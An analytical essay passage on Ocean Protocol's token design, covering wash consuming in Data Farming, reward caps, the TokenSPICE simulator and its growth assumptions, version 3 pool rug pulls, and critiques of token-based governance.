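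Measuring the value of purchases instead of their number means that a hundred sales at a trivial price count for little. But a publisher can still inflate the measure, because she sets the price. In the guide's example, a publisher called Alice locks 10 OCEAN, prices her dataset at 100 OCEAN and buys it from herself three times, which creates a volume of 300 OCEAN. The guide notes that her stake can be small if nobody else stakes on her dataset. So staking, the half of the curated proofs market that was supposed to make people risk money on their judgment, no longer had much effect.

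The profit depends on the fees. Ocean Protocol's *Fees* lists a charge of 0.1% for exchanging OCEAN for a dataset's access tokens, and 0.03 access tokens each time someone uses the data. Together they come to 3.1% of the price. If B's dataset in the example above cost 10 OCEAN, B would pay itself 980 OCEAN for the 98 extra purchases and spend about 30 OCEAN on fees, plus the blockchain's own transaction charges. The reward would go up by about 8,900.

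Ocean Protocol expected fake purchases to end by the 29th weekly round at the latest, because fees would by then exceed the rewards. When the budget is fixed and everyone's share is proportional to volume, each extra OCEAN of fake volume earns roughly the budget divided by total volume. With a budget of 12,000 OCEAN and fees of 3.1%, faking purchases is profitable until total volume reaches about 387,000 OCEAN a week. This is much like Budish's zero-profit condition for Bitcoin, except that participants spend their rewards on fees instead of electricity. The fees go back to the community, but by the time faking volume stops being profitable, buyers can learn very little about quality from it.

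### Ranks and caps

Ocean Protocol's *Volume DF* sets out later rules that dealt with the problem more directly. The program ranked datasets by volume and gave the most OCEAN to the highest, the next most to the second, and so on. Extra fake volume therefore helped only if it lifted a dataset past another one. The program then divided each dataset's tokens among its stakers and applied two caps.

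One cap limited rewards to a yield of 125% a year, or about 2.4% a week. Alice, with 10 OCEAN locked, could collect at most 0.24 OCEAN a week however much of her own data she bought. B, with 5,000 locked, could collect at most about 120.

Ocean Protocol added the other cap, which tied rewards to fees, to prevent wash consuming. For ordinary data, a reward could not exceed the dataset's volume multiplied by 0.001. Someone who spent 100 OCEAN on their own data could therefore earn at most 0.1 OCEAN, the same amount they lost to the 0.1% exchange fee, and any transaction charge left them with a loss. The loss was larger for datasets priced in tokens with the higher exchange fee of 0.2%.

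The fee on use would add another 3 OCEAN to the cost at face value, but publishers create their own access tokens, so losing a few may not matter to them. The choice of 0.001 makes sense if the designers counted only the fee that is harder for a cheating publisher to avoid.

The caps may still have left a gap, because Ocean Protocol lists them among the steps for each staker. If each staker on a dataset could collect up to the full volume cap, a publisher could stake from several accounts and collect up to the cap from each, which would make buying their own dataset profitable again.

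Another rule had the opposite effect. It counted publishers' stakes on their own datasets double, which rewarded the people best placed to buy their own data.

The volume cap also weakened the incentive for honest publishers. An earlier version of Ocean Protocol's *Data Farming* page lists a budget of 112,500 OCEAN a week for volume-based rewards. If the cap applied to each dataset as a whole, ordinary data would have needed weekly sales of 112.5 million OCEAN to earn the full budget. This problem is hard to avoid when a program cannot distinguish real customers from publishers using second accounts. If the reward per sale is higher than the fees, publishers can profit by faking sales. If it is lower, the reward only refunds part of the fees and gives people little reason to publish anything new.

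The cap was higher for prediction feeds, which are streams of forecasts of whether cryptocurrency prices will rise or fall. It was 0.201 times volume, 201 times the cap for other data. The multiplier depended on fees, so the feeds presumably carried a fee of around 20%. Ocean Protocol recommended them to stakers as "a good bet". The program began as a way to increase the supply of relevant AI data, but it was now steering people toward short-term price forecasts because high fees made their volume expensive to fake.

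The goal had also shifted. According to the same earlier page, Data Farming rewarded people "all in the name of driving data consume volume", a measure that had started as a stand-in for relevance. Half of the weekly budget of 300,000 OCEAN went to people for locking up their tokens, whether or not they had anything to do with data. McConaghy had already noticed that use needed its own incentive. *Ocean Market Balancer Simulations* (McConaghy, 2021) lists "Incentivize for actual consumption" among the goals for a new version of the marketplace, but not among those for the previous version.

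### The end of the program

Ocean ended both the volume-based rewards and the payments for locking tokens on 3 May 2024, and gave veOCEAN holders a one-off distribution of tokens. Holders still had to wait for their locks to expire, which could take up to four years. Weekly payments for running prediction bots continued for a time, but Ocean had cut them to 100 USDC (about $100). Ocean Protocol's current *Data Farming* page lists no active rewards.

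There seems to be no published evidence on whether Data Farming increased genuine use of data. Ocean Protocol reported yields to stakers, historically 5–20% a year, but these measure only what people earned. Consume volume isn't a reliable measure of genuine use either, because it includes wash consuming. A researcher would need to identify purchases by accounts with no link to the publisher, then compare them before the program, during it and after May 2024. Even then, a rise might reflect a better marketplace or a more active cryptocurrency market, since Ocean didn't randomly exclude any datasets from rewards to provide a comparison group.

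## Simulation, verification and testing on live markets

Before manufacturing a circuit, chip designers simulate it, then search for the conditions most likely to break it. McConaghy wanted token designers to meet the same standard. When he wrote in 2018, manufacturing a design on a modern process cost more than $50 million, and engineers had been using circuit simulators since the 1970s. Token designers had "barely any tools", but they were launching systems they hoped would be worth billions.

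In his 2021 slides on Ocean's marketplace, McConaghy gives the example of an oscillator in a phase-locked loop, a circuit that keeps signals in step. The oscillator had to work under 3,375 combinations of conditions such as temperature and supply voltage. Simulating them all would have taken 65.6 hours on one processor core. A program checked the circuit with 171 simulations in 3.3 hours, almost 20 times faster. Tools of this kind use an optimizer to search for the conditions under which the circuit performs worst. If the circuit passes under those conditions, the engineer accepts it. The program did not simulate the other 3,204 combinations, so the result depends on the optimizer having found the real worst case.

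Rare failures matter too. One memory chip in the slides has 64,000 sense amplifiers, which read the stored bits. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of failing, about 6% of chips would contain a bad one. Engineers can estimate such small probabilities because factories measure how much transistors vary, but nobody has comparable measurements of how people will react to a new token.

For token systems, McConaghy proposed three stages of verification:

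1. People discuss the design, starting with one or two and ending with everyone who has an important stake in it.
2. Designers model it in software, moving from a spreadsheet to a simulation with many participants and then to one that closely matches the real system.
3. They launch it and gradually raise the amount of money at risk, leaving participants to decide how much risk to take.

A chip maker finishes testing before customers depend on the chip. Here the last stage uses the customers' own money.

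### A simulator for token systems

McConaghy built much of TokenSPICE, a simulator named after SPICE, the standard program for simulating circuits. On each pass of its loop, every agent takes a step. An agent might be a fund that pays grants when they are due, or a publisher that sometimes puts a new dataset on sale. Each agent has a wallet and tries to earn money. A "netlist", the circuit designer's word for a list of parts and their connections, specifies which agents take part and how they interact. The user chooses what to measure, such as revenue or the number of tokens, and plots it over time.

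The first version described everything in ordinary Python. In the later version, agents can also call the real contracts, which run on a private copy of the Ethereum virtual machine, the software that executes contracts on Ethereum. Designers no longer have to translate a contract into equations, a step that can introduce errors. But they still have to write the behavior of buyers, publishers and speculators themselves, and it may not match how real people act.

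McConaghy used the first version to model the whole of Ocean over a simulated 20 years. He and Julien Thevenard of the investment firm Fabric had worked out Ocean's design over eight weeks. Data marketplaces would pay a small part of their revenue to the network. The network would use 5% of this income to buy and destroy OCEAN, and spend the rest on developers and other workers to help the marketplaces grow. To fund this work in the early years, Ocean would also release 51% of all OCEAN over several decades.

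McConaghy began by simulating publishers, marketplaces and buyers separately, but found this too complex for the questions he had. He replaced them with a single block called "Data Ecosystem". He could therefore use the model to study long-term funding, but not publishers who bought their own data.

### The growth curve

The block grew according to a curve that McConaghy chose. In his description, the annual growth rate is

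g = −11.8% + 53.3% × (1 − 0.5^(r/0.6))

where r is spending on research and development divided by the network's revenue. With no spending, growth is −11.8% a year. With unlimited spending, it approaches 41.5%. He applied the same rate to the number of marketplaces and to the revenue of each one, so the two compound.

When r is 0.6, growth is halfway between the limits, at about 14.9% a year. Total marketplace revenue then grows by 32% a year (1.149 × 1.149 − 1). With no spending, it shrinks by about 22%, although the slide gives 25%. The error probably came from taking the square root of 1.25, which is 1.118, and then changing the sign of the 11.8% growth. A 25% decline would need a floor of −13.4%.

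That error is small next to the effect of the curve. With the halfway point at r = 0.6, revenue grows 32% a year, which multiplies it by about 250 over 20 years. The same spending would multiply revenue by about 20,000 if the halfway point were 0.3, and by only four and a half if it were 1.2. McConaghy noted that 0.6 was much higher than the value he had used before, so his earlier runs had assumed an even better return on spending.

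The design also made fast growth nearly automatic. If workers received all network revenue except the 5% used to destroy tokens, r would never fall much below 0.95. At that level, the curve gives growth of 53% a year, not counting the reserved tokens.

McConaghy based the curve on a comparison with companies. He wrote that large, slow-growing ones may spend 5% of sales on research, while firms such as Facebook, Amazon and Apple spend 30–50% and grow by 20–40% a year. His curve doesn't fit these examples very well. On it, a business that spends 5% shrinks by 17% a year, and one that spends 30–50% grows by about 8–25%. The comparison also doesn't show that the spending causes the growth, since a company with fast-rising sales can afford more research.

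### Releasing the reserved tokens

McConaghy used the model to compare three schedules for releasing the 51% of OCEAN held in reserve. An even release over ten years made funding stop too suddenly. A schedule like Bitcoin's, which would release half the reserve in four years and half of the remainder in the next four, avoided the sudden stop. But it would push down the price by putting too many tokens on the market in the early years.

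He chose a "ratcheted" version of the Bitcoin-style schedule, which would run at 10% of the normal rate for six months, 25% for the next six, 50% for another year and a half, and then at the full rate. That works out to about 3% of the reserve in the first year, compared with 10% under the even schedule and 16% under the plain Bitcoin-style one. This choice depends less on the growth curve than the revenue forecasts do, because the even schedule's sudden stop and the plain Bitcoin-style schedule's large early release come from the shapes of the schedules and would show up in a spreadsheet.

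McConaghy thought it might be best to raise the rate by hand until the last step, then fix the schedule in code. In September 2022, the Ocean Protocol Foundation still described a Bitcoin-like schedule with a ramp-up period.

A dispute later arose over the reserve. In 2024 Ocean joined an alliance with two other AI projects, Fetch.ai and SingularityNET, and holders of the members' tokens could exchange them for Fetch.ai's token, FET. Bubblemaps, a company that traces blockchain transactions, reported in its newsletter *From CEX Liquidations to DEX "Liquidations"* that on 1 July 2025 a wallet belonging to the Ocean team converted 661 million OCEAN into FET worth about $191 million. Bubblemaps describes the tokens as supposedly meant for community incentives and Data Farming. By mid-October, Unchained reported, nearly 270 million FET had gone to the exchange Binance or to a private trading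 firm, and the head of Fetch.ai had publicly accused Ocean of unauthorized transfers.

The Ocean Protocol Foundation denied the theft allegation and said that a separate entity, Ocean Expeditions, still held the community tokens (Okoth, 2025, *Ocean Protocol Denies Token Theft Allegations as ASI Alliance Rift Deepens*). According to its opponents' summary in the ASI Alliance's *To the ASI & Ocean Communities*, Ocean maintains that the community body oceanDAO set up Ocean Expeditions in June 2025 and that the Foundation does not control oceanDAO.

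The planned schedule did not hold the tokens back, whoever had the right to them. The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET* puts the unconverted 19% of OCEAN at roughly 270 million, which implies a total of about 1.4 billion. The 661 million would then be about 90% of the 51% reserve. Even if the ratcheted schedule had started at the end of 2020, it would have released only about a third of the reserve by July 2025. McConaghy's model treated the release as a function of time and had no agent that could decide to move the tokens sooner.

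### Testing the marketplace on its users

Ocean tested its marketplace much less thoroughly than McConaghy's chip standard would suggest. Version 3, which opened in autumn 2020, let publishers give a dataset its own liquidity pool, a shared reserve of OCEAN and a "datatoken" that gave access to the data. Anyone could use the pool to swap one token for the other at a price set by a formula. People staked on a dataset by adding OCEAN to its pool, and in return they received a share of the pool and its trading fees.

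Ocean borrowed the pool design from Balancer, an existing exchange. McConaghy says the team discussed the market with someone at Balancer and tested the code, but did not run a high-fidelity simulation of how the tokens would behave. He didn't think a simulation was worth the time because such pools were already live elsewhere. The team launched the market as a beta with many warnings. He wrote "Test in prod" with a winking face. Some users made money and others lost money.

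The team then changed the pools' weights, which determine how much of a pool's value is in each token, raising OCEAN's share from 10% to 50% and then to 70%. Under Balancer's formula, a publisher who puts 100 datatokens into a pool at a starting price of 1 OCEAN each must also add about 11 OCEAN at a 10% share, 100 at 50% and 233 at 70%. If someone then spends 10 OCEAN on datatokens, the price doubles at a 10% share but rises by 21% at 50% and 15% at 70%. McConaghy says the change "helped a lot". But publishers could still keep their costs down by putting in very few datatokens, which kept prices volatile.

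The weights did not solve a worse problem. In *OceanONDA V4 is now live with data NFTs* (2022), Ocean Protocol says that large holders had pulled out of version 3 pools at other stakers' expense, which it calls "rug pulls". An example with equal weights and no fees shows how this could happen:

1. A publisher creates 100 datatokens for almost nothing and puts them in a pool with 100 OCEAN.
2. Other people stake 300 OCEAN. Balancer's formula gives them half of the pool, and the datatoken's price rises from 1 OCEAN to 4, though nobody has bought any data.
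3. The publisher cashes in the other half entirely in OCEAN and receives 300.
4. The stakers now own a pool that contains 100 OCEAN and 100 datatokens, and the price is back to 1.

The publisher has gained 200 OCEAN from the stakers, who now hold datatokens that perhaps nobody wants. Finding this takes a few lines of arithmetic, so a spreadsheet from McConaghy's second stage could have exposed it before launch. Balancer's pools already worked, but mostly for tokens that no single pool member could create at will.

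Ocean responded with one-sided staking in version 4, which it launched in June 2022. When someone staked OCEAN, the contract created enough datatokens to keep the price steady, and it destroyed datatokens when they withdrew. In the example, the contract would add 300 new datatokens to the pool to match the stakers' 300 OCEAN, leaving the price at 1. The publisher could then take back only about 100 OCEAN, and the stakers' 300 would remain in the pool.

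People could still move the price by trading, and a publisher with many datatokens could sell them into the pool. McConaghy therefore wanted to release the publisher's own datatokens gradually. He chose this after comparing nine variants against a list of goals, again by reasoning. In May 2021 he planned to reproduce version 3's observed problems in TokenSPICE and then try version 4's contracts in the same conditions. This would have been a good test, since a model that could not reproduce the old problems would be poor evidence that the new design fixed them. He had connected the contracts but not finished the simulated people, and wrote of the remaining work, "THIS IS A LOT!" TokenSPICE now comes with netlists for both versions, but these are models to run and do not themselves show whether version 4 fixed the problems.

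Ocean Protocol also reported that trading volume in the pools had been 100 times the volume of data use, and presented this as a chance for marketplace operators to earn more fees. But the system was meant to increase the supply of useful data, and the high trading volume was a sign that most of the activity was speculation.

Ocean Market soon dropped the pools. By 1 September 2022, less than three months after the launch, the Ocean Protocol Foundation was describing the market as a place for fixed-price sales, though the foundation still offered pools to developers. Stakers now used veOCEAN, which protected them from rug pulls more simply, because another staker's withdrawal could not affect their locked tokens.

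### From simulation to automatic design

In chip design tools, the simulator runs inside an optimizer, which produced the 20-fold saving in McConaghy's oscillator example. TokenSPICE's developers list verification and design-space exploration (a systematic search among possible designs) as things they would like to see. They stopped maintaining the program in mid-2023.

McConaghy hoped to go much further and evolve contracts automatically. He thought the fastest route was to adapt MOJITO, his circuit-design program, by replacing its circuit blocks with blocks of contract code. TokenSPICE would score each contract by simulating many agents using it. He also suggested evolving the low-level instructions that Ethereum executes, and evolving attackers and defenders against each other to improve security. TokenSPICE doesn't include a tool for any of this, and the proposals seem never to have been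 carried out.

They would also have run into "cheats" again. An optimizer would find contracts that worked well for the simulated agents, including any that relied on mistakes in their behavior. Evolving the attackers as well might expose some of these contracts, but only through attacks that the simulation allowed.

Michael Zargham, whose firm BlockScience developed the simulation package cadCAD, approaches token design through systems engineering. As Damjanovic (2022) explains in *Token Engineering and Design of complex systems*, a cadCAD user first defines the system's state, meaning the quantities that describe it at a given moment. "Policy functions" represent what people or parts of the system do in that state, and "state update functions" calculate the next one. For an Ocean pool, the state might be the amount of each token, a policy might be how much stakers withdraw when the price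 falls, and the update would subtract that amount from the pool. The user can run the model many times with different random events, or try a range of values for each setting.

cadCAD can model a system before anyone has written a contract, so Damjanovic recommends it for early design and TokenSPICE for checking code later on. Engineers can also keep a cadCAD model running beside a live system as a "digital twin" and try out proposed rule changes on it first. McConaghy had a similar plan to copy the current state of a live blockchain into TokenSPICE. With either program, someone still has to decide how the stakers will behave.

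A later project tried to infer behavior from prices. Wang and Kampakis (2024), in *Modeling Speculative Trading Patterns in Token Markets*, used a simulator called TokenLab to study LINK, the token of the Chainlink network, from January 2020 to July 2024. TokenLab can calculate a token's price as

C = T × H / M

C is the price, T is the daily value of transactions, H is the average time people hold a token and M is the number of tokens. Wang and Kampakis used LINK's real supply and trading volume, then added speculators who accounted for 30%, 50% or 70% of trading and sold once they had made or lost a set percentage.

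Without speculators, the simulated price was on average 50% too low while LINK was rising and about 80% too low afterwards. When short-term speculators did 70% of the trading, the average error during the rise was 2%. With a more balanced group, the average error during the fall that followed was 1%.

These results are weaker than they look. Doubling the assumed holding time in the formula doubles the price, so the gap without speculators depends partly on that assumption. Wang and Kampakis also divided the history into phases and afterwards picked the speculators that best fit each one. The average error can be near zero even when individual errors are large, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The exercise offers a possible explanation of LINK's past price, but it doesn't test whether TokenLab can predict how people will respond to a new rule.

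### Who changes the rules

McConaghy did not expect simulation to be enough. He worried about the difficulty of modeling people and about "black swans", rare shocks that nobody thinks to include. He suggested limiting the damage from such shocks instead of trying to predict them, and paying people to invent attacks as part of the simulation. Ocean did something similar when it opened version 4 to public testing on Immunefi, a site for reporting bugs, though testers there were looking for security flaws.

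McConaghy's main remedy was to let the community change the rules when they go wrong. Ethereum's community did this when it gave up mining, and Ocean's staff did it week by week in Data Farming. But this only works if the people who control the rules want to fix them.

The media scholar Nathan Schneider doubts that incentives can settle that question. In *Cryptoeconomics as a Limitation on Governance*, he draws on interviews with people from 13 blockchain projects and his own participation in several. Cryptoeconomics combines economic incentives with cryptography to guide what people do. Schneider admires what it has achieved, but argues that relying on it narrows the ways a community can govern itself.

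McConaghy's first reason is that a blockchain identifies accounts rather than people. One vote per person is hard to enforce because anyone can open more accounts. Most projects therefore assign votes by token, which leaves the rich in charge. In version 3 of Ocean's market, a token vote would have given large holders the most say over whether to stop them from draining the pools.

Schneider also thinks incentives leave out motives such as duty and solidarity. He describes Kleros, a blockchain court whose jurors stake tokens and earn rewards for choosing the winning answer. In December 2020 a Kleros jury had to decide whether Joe Biden had won the US presidential election, to settle bets on it. The jurors correctly decided that he had, but they had a financial reason to guess what other jurors would choose and no duty to discuss the case together. McConaghy worried that payment would spoil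 people's existing motives. Schneider has the broader worry that a system built only on payment has no place for those motives even if they survive.

Schneider also worries about harm to outsiders. Bitcoin's miners have little reason to take the effects of their electricity use into account, and a vote among them wouldn't change that. He wants communities to keep markets inside a political system that can consider the common good, for example through cooperatives with one vote per member or a council that can enforce a project's mission.

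Vitalik Buterin, the founder of Ethereum, accepts part of this criticism. Schneider quotes him as writing in 2018 that "plutocracy is still bad" and that the answer was "what we've been saying all along: cryptoeconomics". In 2021 Buterin called for projects to move beyond token voting, and pointed to systems that would let people prove they are unique individuals or have contributed to the project. If these worked, designers could use cryptography and incentives to support something closer to democracy.

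Schneider welcomes such experiments, but notes that no method of identifying unique people is widely used yet. Some methods require a video recording or biometric data, which may deter less committed users. Without a reliable check, voting rules that favor small holders give large holders a reason to split their tokens among many accounts, as Ocean's logarithmic reward formula did.
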